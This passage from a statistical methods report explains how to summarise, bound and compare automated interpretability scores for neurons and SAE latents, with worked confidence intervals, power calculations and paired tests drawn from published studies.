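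Sometimes the published mean and standard deviation are enough to detect a failure. Kopf and colleagues also tested 50 output neurons of a DenseNet161 with their correct labels and obtained an AUC of 0.99 ± 0.08. With that mean, the 50 scores fall short of 1 by only about 0.5 in total. If that shortfall were spread evenly, the standard deviation would be close to zero. A standard deviation of 0.08 requires at least one neuron to have scored about 0.62 or lower, even after allowing for rounding. For example, 49 perfect scores and a single 0.43 would produce the published result. So the test or the image generator apparently failed on at least one correct label, which the mean alone would not suggest.

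### Simulation scores spread more than detection scores

Van der Ben and colleagues measured several scores on the same sets of SAE latents, about 250 per experiment. The table shows averages and standard deviations for some of them. The first two rows are for the same SAE of Pythia-160M, tested on the Pile and on GitHub code.

| Model and text | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
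| Pythia-160M, the Pile | 0.705 ± 0.255 | 0.655 ± 0.086 | 0.559 ± 0.091 |
| Pythia-160M, code | 0.567 ± 0.415 | 0.688 ± 0.136 | 0.533 ± 0.097 |
| Apertus-8B, the Pile | 0.532 ± 0.418 | 0.694 ± 0.146 | 0.523 ± 0.115 |

In each row, the standard deviation of simulation scores is about three times that of detection scores. Half of this difference comes from the scales. Guessing scores 0 in simulation and 0.5 in detection, so the range from chance to a perfect score is half as wide for detection. Dividing each standard deviation on the Pile by its range gives 0.26 for simulation and 0.17 for detection. Simulation scores still vary about 1.5 times as much, and the ratio is nearly the same on code.

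The remaining difference probably reflects what the tests require. Simulated activations can correlate with the real ones strongly, not at all, or negatively. In detection, a precise explanation and a vague one may lead to the same answers on a handful of snippets, and so to the same score. Across all the conditions shown, the seven latents that van der Ben and colleagues discuss as examples have only four different detection scores (0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65), while their simulation scores range from −0.47 to 0.88.

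A small standard deviation doesn't make detection better at ranking latents, because small errors can change the order of latents with nearly the same score. For any of these scores, the standard deviation across units includes both real differences between latents and noise, since the same latent can score differently when tested again.

Changing the text from the Pile to code raised the standard deviation of simulation scores from 0.255 to 0.415 and lowered their average by 0.138. A bell curve can't describe the scores on code, since it would place about 15% of latents above the maximum of 1. One distribution that would fit has 65% of latents at 0.87 and the rest at 0, so no latent scores near the average of 0.57. A smoother distribution with a long tail into negative scores would also fit. In the first case, about a third of the explanations would fail completely on code and the others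 would work well. In the second, explanations would fail to many different degrees.

The average detection score moved the other way, from 0.655 to 0.688. Code looks slightly easier than the Pile on one score and harder on another, and more varied on both. Latents with few activating snippets could explain part of the extra variation, since a score based on very few positive examples is more likely to be extremely high or low. Some latents might also be good detectors of code in general but hard to predict token by token.

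### Layers and kinds of unit

A layer's average score falls with depth in GPT-2 XL, but Kopf and colleagues found that it rises with depth in ResNet18. Early neurons in vision models tend to respond to edges, textures and other patterns that are hard to put into words, while later ones respond to objects that have names. In language models, the early layers are closer to individual words, which may make them easier to explain.

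Such differences add surprisingly little to the spread over a whole model. If layers have equal numbers of neurons, the overall variance (the squared standard deviation) is the average variance within layers plus the variance of the layer averages:

$$
\sigma^2_{\text{overall}} = \overline{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}
$$

The four layer averages that Liu and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B range from 0.390 to 0.516, with a standard deviation of about 0.056. If scores within each layer had a standard deviation of 0.25, similar to that of the simulation scores on the Pile, pooling the layers would raise the standard deviation only to 0.256. Most of the variation would be between neurons in the same layer, so restricting a study to one layer wouldn't make its scores much more uniform.

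The type of SAE also matters, though not in a consistent way. van der Ben and colleagues compared three types. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs limit the number of active latents in the same way, but Matryoshka also arranges its latents in nested groups. The standard type relies on a penalty on activations instead. The simulation scores were:

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.682 ± 0.302 | 0.508 ± 0.436 |
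| Matryoshka | 0.602 ± 0.435 | 0.675 ± 0.241 |
| Standard | 0.756 ± 0.221 | 0.637 ± 0.259 |

Matryoshka has the largest spread of the three on Pythia-160M and the smallest on Apertus-8B, so its spread on one model is a poor guide to its spread on the other. For planning, a pilot study on the model of interest is therefore safer than a standard deviation from a paper on a different model, even if the SAE type is the same.

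Within a single SAE, latents that contribute a lot to the model's activations may be less interpretable than the rest. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures a latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation across all latents on an input. It concludes from an evaluation of hundreds of SAEs that the most dominant latents are systematically less interpretable. The SAEs had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, but the 10 most frequently active ones accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE and over 30% in some.

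A random sample would rarely reveal this pattern. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, the size used for Pythia-160M, a random sample of 50 has a 3% chance of including at least one member of a particular group of 10. A small sample will usually miss both the best-explained neurons of GPT-2 XL and the most dominant SAE latents, and those latents matter more than you would expect from so small a group.

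An earlier study of vision models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), tested two plausible ways to tell from activations alone which units are easy to explain. It found no meaningful relation between human measurements of a unit's interpretability and either how clearly localized its peak of activation was or how few images it was active on.

Measuring interpretability is slow when people do it. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced an automatic score for units of vision models that correlates well with existing human measurements. With such a score, a study can measure the distribution over a whole layer instead of guessing its shape from 50 units. The distribution would still be of automatic scores, which may disagree with human judgments on the unusual units in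 the tails even if they agree across a collection of units.

### When to use the median, quantiles or a share

The average is useful for estimating what score to expect from a unit picked at random, but for many other purposes a different summary of the same scores is more useful.

The median is the middle score when units are ranked by score. It is useful when a minority of very low or very high scores pulls the average away from the rest. In the invented distribution for code, 65% of latents score 0.87 and the rest score 0, so the median is 0.87 and the average is 0.57. The median describes a typical latent much better here, but it doesn't show that 35% of the explanations failed, and it would still be 0.87 if 49% had failed.

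The tenth and ninetieth percentiles describe the tails of the distribution, which the median does not. 90% of units score at or above the tenth percentile, so it indicates how bad the weaker explanations are. The ninetieth percentile indicates how good the better ones are. In a sample of 50 units, only about five scores fall below the tenth percentile and about five above the ninetieth, so estimating extreme quantiles requires a larger sample.

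Researchers can also use quantiles to choose units for a more labor-intensive test. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people clicked on places in images, and each feature of a vision model received a score based on how active it was at those places. The score was scaled so that a click at the feature's mean activation counted as 0.5, whether the feature was active in one spot or across the whole image. The researchers then divided each model's features into ten equal groups by score and drew about 30 at random from each group, and people described these 300 or so features in words. This design covers the whole range of scores evenly, but it would hardly improve the odds of including a type of unit as rare as one in 300.

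The share of neurons that score above a threshold is useful to anyone who needs explanations of a certain quality. A researcher who plans to use only neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8, for example, needs to know that about 0.3% of GPT-2 XL's neurons qualify. A layer's average score doesn't provide that information. A sample of 50 neurons doesn't either, because it can only give a share of 0%, 2%, 4% and so on. About 85% of such samples would give 0%, and the rest would overestimate the share at least sixfold.

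The choice of threshold can also change the result a lot. If a score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of 98.5% of neurons, 1.5% score higher, several times the share that reaches 0.8. Researchers who pick a threshold after seeing the scores could make a method look much better or worse, so they should fix it in advance or plot the full distribution. A plot of 50 scores takes little space and shows whether an average of 0.57 comes from 50 mediocre explanations or a mixture of good ones and failures.

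## Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval for a small sample

We can use the table entry from the first section, 0.62 ± 0.25 over 50 neurons, to estimate how far off the average is likely to be. We first calculate the standard error, then use it to calculate a confidence interval.

Researchers estimate the standard deviation, the spread between units, from *n* scores *yᵢ* with average *ȳ* as

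$$
s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)^2}
$$

The standard error measures how precisely the sample determines the average. If the units are independent random draws from a population with standard deviation σ, the variance of the sum of their scores is *n*σ². The average is that sum divided by *n*, so its variance is *n*σ² divided by *n*², or σ²/*n*. Taking the square root and putting in the estimate *s* gives

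$$
\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}
$$

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range for the target average. In a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the center, so the simplest interval is

$$
\bar y \pm 1.96\times\text{SE}
$$

Miller (2024) recommends this interval in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language-model benchmarks. A benchmark's questions correspond to the neurons in this report.

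For the table entry, the standard error is 0.25 divided by the square root of 50, or 0.035. The 95% confidence interval is 0.62 ± 0.07, or 0.55 to 0.69. If 100 teams each drew their own 50 neurons from the same layer and computed an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the layer's average. The interval estimates that average, not the range of individual neurons' scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 22% of neurons would score between 0.55 and 0.69.

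The table shows the half-width, the number after the ±, for other sample sizes with the same standard deviation. The last column uses a multiplier larger than 1.96 to correct for the small number of units.

| Units scored | Standard error | Half-width with 1.96 | Half-width with *t* multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.155 | 0.179 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.110 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
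| 100 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 300 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 600 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

With ten neurons, the average score could easily be off by 0.15, while with 300 it is probably within 0.03 of the true average. The standard deviation is 0.25 in every row because scoring more neurons doesn't change how much scores vary from neuron to neuron.

One study reported an average score of 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 over 50 neurons, and another reported 0.87 over 100. The first had a standard deviation of 0.08, so these formulas give a confidence interval of about 0.93 to 0.97. Even if the second had a standard deviation as high as 0.2, its interval would only reach 0.91. The choice of neurons therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the two teams' procedures probably differed in a way that affected the scores.

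### How many units a given precision takes

Researchers can also start from the half-width *h* they want and solve for the number of units:

$$
n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2
$$

With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a half-width of 0.02, the required sample size is 24.5 squared, or about 600 units. A half-width of 0.05 requires about 96 units, and 0.01 requires about 2,400. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many units.

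The required sample size depends just as strongly on the standard deviation. For CLIP-Dissect's AUCs on ResNet-50, 62 neurons would be enough for ±0.02. The simulation scores of Pythia-160M's latents on code had a standard deviation of 0.415, so the same margin would require over 1,650 latents. Researchers who can't estimate the standard deviation can assume 0.5, the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1, and plan for 2,401 units.

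Automatically scoring 600 units would cost about 56 dollars at the rate in the study of language-specific concepts.

### When the sample is a large part of the layer

The formulas so far assume a population so large that the sample hardly uses any of it up. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, *N*, and researchers don't score the same one twice. Once they have scored them all, they know the layer's average exactly, apart from any error in the scores themselves. The finite-population correction takes this into account:

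$$
\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1-\frac{n}{N}}
$$

For 50 of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's late layer, the correction factor is 0.988. It lowers the half-width only from 0.069 to 0.068, so it can be left out. At this scale, precision depends mainly on how many neurons are scored, not on their share of the layer. Fifty neurons from a layer of 2,048 give almost the same precision as 50 from the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

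The correction becomes useful for larger samples. For 984 of 2,048 neurons, the number that Oikarinen and colleagues scored for their slowest method, it would reduce the standard error by 28% if the neurons were a random sample. It also lowers the number of units needed. If the uncorrected formula gives *n* with index 0, the corrected number is

$$
n=\frac{n_0}{1+n_0/N}
$$

A half-width of 0.02 for this layer therefore takes about 464 neurons instead of 600.

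Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, predicted how much less precise a benchmark score becomes when its problems come from fewer sources, and measured how far off the predictions were without the correction. One benchmark had math problems built from templates, and some of Qiu's samples used 30 of the 40 templates at one difficulty level. Leaving out the correction made the predictions wrong by 13 to 21%. The error was 25 to 35% on a benchmark of coding tasks from 12 software repositories.

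The correction is appropriate only if the claim is about that one layer. Miller treats benchmark questions as draws from an infinite population of possible questions, so no correction applies even if the model answers every question in the benchmark. A researcher who wants to generalize from one trained network to others like it is in a similar position, but also faces the problem that neurons from one network are not a random sample of neurons from all such networks.

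### The standard deviation is also an estimate

The 0.25 in the table entry comes from the same 50 neurons as the average, and another 50 would give a somewhat different value. If the scores are close to a bell curve, the typical relative error of *s* is about

$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}
$$

The typical error in *s* is 24% for 10 units, 10% for 50 and 4% for 300. An error of 10% in *s* makes the interval 10% too wide or too narrow, so the ±0.07 could just as well have been ±0.063 or ±0.076.

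Error in the estimated standard deviation matters more for planning, because the required number of neurons depends on the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a pilot study of 50 neurons gives a standard deviation of 0.25. For bell-shaped scores, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.21 to 0.31, so estimating the mean score with a 95% interval of half-width 0.02 could require about 420 to 930 neurons. If the pilot had only ten neurons and gave the same estimate, the range would be about 280 to 2,000, which is too wide to give much guidance.

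Skewed scores make *s* even less reliable. If 88% of a layer's neurons score 0.97 and the rest score 0.63, the typical error of *s* in a sample of 50 neurons is about 17%, because *s* depends mainly on how many low-scoring neurons are in the sample.

### The *t* interval

With few units, *s* is often too small by chance, and an interval based on 1.96 is then too narrow. The *t* interval compensates by using a larger multiplier, which depends on *n* − 1, the number of degrees of freedom:

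$$
\bar y \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}
$$

The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 for 10 units, 2.01 for 50 and 1.97 for 300.

Here are ten invented scores: 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. Their average is 0.70. The squared distances from the average sum to 0.7008, and dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.279. The standard error is 0.279 divided by the square root of 10, or 0.088. Multiplying the standard error by 2.26 gives a half-width of 0.20, so the confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.90. Using 1.96 instead would give an interval from 0.53 to 0.87.

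If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% *t* interval covers the target average in exactly 95% of samples, even with very few neurons. This exact coverage requires the sample's standard deviation to be independent of its average, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Scores with a maximum of 1 usually violate this condition. For example, a sample that happens to contain only well-explained neurons has an average that is too high and a standard deviation that is too low, so its interval is too narrow and may miss the target average.

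As an extreme case, imagine a layer with the same mix of scores as the earlier Sample 2, with 98% of neurons at 0.945 and 2% at 0.17, for an average of 0.93. A random sample of 50 neurons has a 36% chance of including none of the low-scoring ones. All 50 scores are then 0.945, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and the confidence interval is a single point that misses the true average. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true average in only about 64% of samples. Real scores would vary a little around 0.945, but the interval would still be far too narrow whenever the sample contained no low-scoring neurons.

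Another weakness is easier to see. Ten neurons with an average AUC of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.11 have a *t* interval from 0.85 to 1.01, although no average AUC can exceed 1. A logit-*t* interval avoids this by doing the calculation on a scale without limits. One simple version is

$$
\ln\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\;\pm\; t_{n-1}\,\frac{\text{SE}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}
$$

Converting the two ends back to the original scale gives an interval from 0.80 to 0.98, which extends further towards low scores and stays below 1. For the 50 neurons averaging 0.62, the interval is 0.55 to 0.69, the same as the ordinary interval to two decimals. The method needs scores between 0 and 1, so researchers would first have to rescale simulation scores, which can be negative. It doesn't work for the MAD, which has no upper limit.

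### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling by computer. *Spark-LLM-Eval (2026)*, a framework for evaluating language models, uses the percentile version. With the ten scores above, it works like this:

1. Draw ten scores at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw. Some scores will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the average of these ten.
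3. Repeat the first two steps, for example 1,000 times.
4. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the interval.

For these scores, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.85. It extends further below the average of 0.70 than above it, as expected for scores with a long tail at the low end. The bootstrap also works for medians, quantiles and other summaries that have no simple standard-error formula.

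The main weakness of the percentile bootstrap in small samples is that its interval is too narrow. Here it is almost a fifth narrower than the *t* interval. One reason is that the standard deviation of the resample averages is too small by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*), which is a shortfall of 5% with 10 units and 1% with 50. Unlike the *t* interval, the percentile interval also doesn't allow for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation.

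More resampling doesn't solve either problem. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) distinguishes variation from the original sample from variation due to resampling, and drawing more resamples reduces only the second. A million resamples of ten neurons still contain only those ten scores. If a sample from the layer where 2% of explanations fail contains no failures, none of its resamples will contain any.

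The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts the percentile bootstrap's cut-off points to account for skewness. *Spark-LLM-Eval* recommends it over the percentile version for skewed scores, but the improvement is small at the sample sizes common in interpretability.

### Is the simple interval good enough?

Miller justifies the simple interval with the central limit theorem. The average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve even if the scores do not, as long as their variance is finite. The same short formula then works for any kind of score, and readers can apply it to a published table without the raw data. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the summary is complicated.

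Researchers can get the standard error wrong by using a formula that doesn't fit their scores. Miller points out that the report on the Llama 3 language models used the formula for right-or-wrong answers even when scores took fractional values, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide. For the 50 neurons averaging 0.62, that formula would give a standard error of 0.069 instead of 0.035.

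Bowyer and colleagues object that a small benchmark may have too few scores to count as "many". They simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 right-or-wrong questions and checked how often each interval contained the model's true accuracy. The simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. They accept that the simple interval is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that better methods are just as easy to use.

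The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller's examples have between 164 and 9,622 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues don't object to the simple interval for thousands of questions. A sample of 50 neurons is clearly small by comparison. But Bowyer and colleagues' simulations use scores of 0 or 1, while most interpretability scores can take values in between.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested scores of that kind by simulation, drawing samples from 14 distributions between 0 and 1. Some were flat, two-peaked or extremely skewed, and in others, 70% of scores were exactly 0 or exactly 1. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average (their coverage). The last column is the lowest coverage for any combination of distribution and sample size.

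| Interval | 15 scores | 50 scores | 100 scores | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 86.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 37.4% |
| BCa bootstrap | 87.4% | 93.4% | 94.7% | 34.5% |
| *t* | 87.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 37.6% |
| Logit-*t* | 95.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% |

Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 scores and recommends the logit-*t* interval for scores between 0 and 1. The logit-*t* interval has better coverage than the *t* interval and is only about 4% wider on average.

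Much of the *t* interval's poor coverage comes from extreme distributions. On scores from real language-model benchmarks, it covered the true average in 93.4% of samples of 15 and 94.8% of samples of 50, compared with 91.6% and 94.5% for the percentile bootstrap. Interpretability scores could resemble either the benchmark scores or the extreme distributions. MILAN's AUCs are spread widely around the middle of the scale and should cause the *t* interval few problems, while CLIP-Dissect's are crowded near 1 and are closer to the extreme distributions.

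The choice of interval hardly matters for 50 neurons with a moderate average. An interval that covers the true average 92.5% of the time instead of 95% is about a tenth too narrow, and the standard deviation itself is typically off by at least that much. The choice matters for averages close to 0 or 1 and for samples of 10 or 20. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give no interval for the 12 Gemma latents in Chen's study.

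INVERT's MAD on the DINO model is 2.70 ± 3.48 over 50 neurons, which gives a *t* interval from 1.7 to 3.7. A few very high scores probably determine both ends, so even this wide interval may understate the uncertainty.

### Intervals for a share of units

The objection to the simple interval is strongest when the result is a share, such as the percentage of neurons that score at least 0.8, because each neuron then counts as 0 or 1. Most random samples of 50 neurons from GPT-2 XL contain none that score this high, although the model has over 1,000 of them. For such a sample, the estimated share and its standard error are both zero, so the simple interval is 0% ± 0%, which implies certainty that no such neurons exist.

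Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share *p̂* is

$$
\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96
$$

For 0 of 50 neurons, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, which includes the true share of about 0.3%. For 3 of 50, it runs from 2.1% to 16.2%, while the simpler normal-approximation interval starts below zero.

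The simple interval works better for shares near the middle of the range, but it is still imperfect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that for true shares of 50 to 70% and fewer than 50 cases, the interval often contains the true share in only around 92.5% of samples.

### Fifty units from one layer

All of these intervals assume that the units are independent draws from the population the claim is about. If researchers sample 50 neurons from one layer and present the average as an estimate for the whole network, the interval does not account for differences between layers.

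The four layer averages that Liu and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of about 0.056. Suppose the standard deviation within a layer is 0.25, and researchers pick *L* layers at random and *m* neurons from each. If all layers are the same size and *L* is small compared with the number of layers, the standard error for the network's average is

$$
\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{L}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{L\,m}}
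$$

For 50 neurons from one layer, the standard error is 0.066, and the half-width is 0.13 instead of 0.07. Scoring every neuron in that layer would only reduce the half-width to 0.11. Scoring ten neurons from each of five layers, still 50 in total, would reduce it to about 0.085. Sampling from all layers avoids the error that comes from choosing only some of them. These half-widths are rough because the standard deviation between layers, 0.056, comes from only four layers.

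Qiu's math benchmark shows the same effect with measured data. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised it to 85%. On the coding benchmark, resampling gave 0% coverage when all 40 tasks came from one repository. A sample from a single source contains no information about how sources differ, so a sample of neurons from a single layer can't be used to estimate how much layers differ.

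### A case of unequal precision

In EleutherAI's 2024 comparison of human and machine explanations, language models explained 350 latents of a GPT-2 SAE, while one of the researchers explained 35 by hand. The human explanations had wider error bars, which EleutherAI attributed to the smaller number of latents. The bars must therefore be standard errors or confidence intervals, since a standard deviation doesn't grow when there are fewer latents.

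With a tenth as many latents, the standard error is about 3.2 times as large if the scores have the same standard deviation. For a standard deviation of 0.1, which is typical of detection scores, the half-width of the confidence interval would be 0.034 for the human explanations and 0.011 for the machine ones. The wide error bars for the human explanations are therefore not evidence that those explanations varied more in quality.

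EleutherAI reasonably concluded that the human and machine explanations were similar, but with only 35 human explanations, it could easily have missed a true difference of 0.02 or 0.03. Explaining thousands more latents by machine would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human explanations. The error bars also don't show how another person's explanations would have scored, since one researcher wrote all 35.

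## Comparing explanation methods on the same units

Papers usually publish average scores to show that one explanation method beats another. For example, Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.94 ± 0.07 for LINE over 100 neurons of a ViT-B/16, and 0.79 ± 0.18 for INVERT on the same neurons. The two ranges overlap between 0.87 and 0.97, so a reader might conclude that the methods are hard to tell apart.

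LINE's average score is higher than INVERT's by much more than sampling error would explain, even though their ± ranges overlap. The paper doesn't label its ± values, but they can only be standard deviations across neurons. A standard error of 0.18 over 100 neurons would require a standard deviation of 1.8, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. The overlap means that some neurons score higher under INVERT than other neurons do under LINE. Comparing the averages requires the standard error of the gap between them, which is only 0.019 even if we ignore that both methods explained the same neurons. The gap is 0.15, nearly eight times that error.

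Two methods' average scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. With 50 units per method and standard deviations of 0.25, each interval extends 0.07 on either side of its average, so the two intervals overlap whenever the averages differ by less than 0.14. But the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the difference exceeds about 0.10.

### The variance of a paired difference

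When both methods explain the same units, a paired comparison uses the difference between the two scores on each unit. Here are five invented neurons:

| Neuron | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

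Each method's scores vary widely because some neurons are much easier to explain than others. The same neurons are easy for both methods, so the difference between the two scores hardly varies from neuron to neuron. Method A scores about 0.06 higher on every neuron, a consistency that the two averages and standard deviations don't show.

Let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the two scores of unit *i*, and *dᵢ* = *aᵢ* − *bᵢ*. The average difference equals the difference of the averages, so pairing leaves the estimated gap unchanged and affects only its error. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across units, expanding the square gives

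$$
\sigma_d^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\big((a-\mu_A)-(b-\mu_B)\big)^2\big]=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B
$$

The standard error of the gap is then

$$
\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}},\qquad
\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}}
$$

The second formula applies when each method explains its own independent sample of units, because the correlation term then disappears.

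Suppose two methods explain the same 50 units. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, and their averages differ by 0.06. The variance of the differences is 0.0625 + 0.0625 − 0.1 = 0.025, so their standard deviation is 0.158 and the standard error of the gap is 0.022. The unpaired formula, which ignores the correlation, gives a standard error of 0.05. The paired 95% interval for the gap is about 0.015 to 0.105. The unpaired interval is about −0.04 to 0.16, which includes zero and so doesn't show which method is better.

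Researchers who have the individual scores can compute the standard deviation of the differences without knowing ρ, but readers can't compute it from a table that gives only separate averages and standard deviations.

Chen's results imply that ρ was about 0.8 for two scorers that tested the same GPT-4 explanations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. One scorer was GPT-4, in the simulations that OpenAI published in 2023. The other was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The average simulation score was 0.160 with GPT-4 (standard error 0.010) and 0.197 with Jev (standard error 0.009). If the two sets of scores were independent, the standard error of the 0.037 gap would be about 0.013. Chen reports a paired standard error of 0.006, and ρ can be calculated from the difference. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between explainers.

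Pairing doesn't always help so much. Chen also gave Jev shuffled explanations, so that each neuron received another neuron's explanation. The gap between real and shuffled explanations was 0.180 with a paired standard error of 0.010, almost exactly what the unpaired formula gives, so the correlation between the two sets of scores was close to zero. This is expected because a wrong explanation's score has little to do with how easy the neuron is to explain. A method that mostly produces wrong explanations would gain just as little from pairing.

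### How many units it takes to find a gap

Power is the probability that a study detects a gap of a given size if the gap really exists. Here "detects" means that the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. For a true gap δ, the number of pairs that gives 80% power is approximately

$$
n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}
$$

The formula uses 0.84 because 80% of the area under a bell curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its center. For a gap of 0.06 and a variance of 0.025, the formula gives 55 units. With independent samples, the variance is 0.125 and each method needs its own 273 units. The paired study therefore requires 110 explanations, two per unit, while the unpaired study requires 546.

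| Correlation between methods | Standard error of the gap with 50 units | Units per method for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 273 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 0.022 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 28 |

With 50 units, the power to detect a gap of 0.06 is about 76% in the paired comparison and 22% in the unpaired one. Low power also distorts statistically significant results. In the unpaired comparison, an estimated gap would be significant only if it were about 0.10 or more, so any unpaired study that correctly found method A to be better would overstate its advantage by at least 60%.

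Fifty units are thus enough to detect a gap of about 0.063 with 80% power if the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8, but only gaps of 0.14 or more if the scores are uncorrelated. Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance, so it is worth running both methods on a couple of dozen units before choosing the sample size.

### Three ways to test paired scores

The paired *t* test divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with the *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. In the worked case, the ratio of 2.7 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.01, so about 1% of samples would show a ratio at least this far from zero if the true average difference were zero. The same calculation gives the confidence interval, which also shows how large the difference could be.

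The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. It tests whether the differences are symmetric around zero. A few extreme values affect it much less than they affect the *t* test, but it can favor the method with the lower average. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.02 on 45 neurons and loses by 0.30 on the other five. The signed-rank test strongly favors A, with a test statistic over four standard errors from its expected value. But A's average is 0.012 lower than B's, and the *t* test shows no clear difference. Whether A is the better method depends on how much those five losses matter to the user.

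A sign test counts only wins and losses. Chen uses it for most comparisons and reports that Jev beat GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons.

The paired bootstrap estimates an interval for the average difference, the difference in medians, or the difference in the share of units above a threshold. It draws units with replacement and keeps each unit's two scores together. Resampling the two columns of scores separately would lose the pairing and give the wider, unpaired interval. With few units, the paired bootstrap interval is too narrow, for the same reasons as the bootstrap interval for a single average.

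The average difference, with its interval, is the natural evidence for a claim that one method has the higher average score. A signed-rank or sign test suits the claim that a method usually does better.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of methods takes ten tests for five methods and 28 for eight. If five methods were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be about 40%. The tests are not quite independent, because each method appears in several pairs, but the chance of a false positive is still above 5%.

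The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The Holm correction gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold.

Chen compared five alternative question formats for Jev with a four-level rating scale on 49 SAE latents. A ten-level scale scored 0.020 lower than the four-level scale, with a *p*-value of 0.044. The Holm correction raised this to 0.089, so the difference was no longer significant at the 0.05 level. Caution about the difference seems justified, since the ten-level scale had a slightly higher average on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons.

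When a table compares many methods, the highest average also tends to be too high. If five equally good methods each have a standard error of 0.035 and independent errors, the highest of the five averages will typically be about 0.04 too high. Scoring all five on the same units reduces the part of this error that the methods don't share to about 0.02 when the correlation between methods is 0.8. Scoring the winner again on a fresh sample removes the upward bias.

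### Units of different models have no partners

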